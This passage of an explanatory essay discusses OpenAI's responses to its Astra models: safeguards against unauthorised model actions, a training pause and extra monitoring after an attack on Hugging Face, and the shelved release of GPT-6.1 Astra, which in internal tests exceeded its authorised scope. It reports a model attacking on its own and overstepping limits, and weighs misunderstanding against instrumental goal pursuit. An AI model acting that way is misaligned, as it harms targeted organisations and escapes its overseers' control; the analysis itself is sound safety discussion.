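Blocking a user's request for an attack also does little to stop a model that decides to attack on its own. Axios reported that OpenAI had designed further safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched, also describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. Some of the company's other precautions apply to any model, whatever its motives. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It made its test environments more isolated, and it added more monitoring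 because it hadn't known about the attack until a week later.

The other decision was about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's hacking features and still release the rest of the model. A tendency to exceed authorised limits is harder to restrict, because it could show up in any task that gives the model access to something valuable. Shelving the release removes every risk that public use would have created, whatever the model's motives, but it also gives up all the benefits of public use. OpenAI still has the model, so any remaining risk depends on what the model can access inside the company.

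GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, but that doesn't prove it was seeking power. It may have misunderstood its limits, in which case better understanding its instructions might make it safer. It may also have understood the limits but ignored them to finish its tasks, as agents sometimes did in *Instrumental Choices*, in which case greater ability might only help it go further beyond them. OpenAI could compare the model's behaviour under vague and explicit limits, checking each time that it understood them, before deciding whether to clarify its instructions or change its training.
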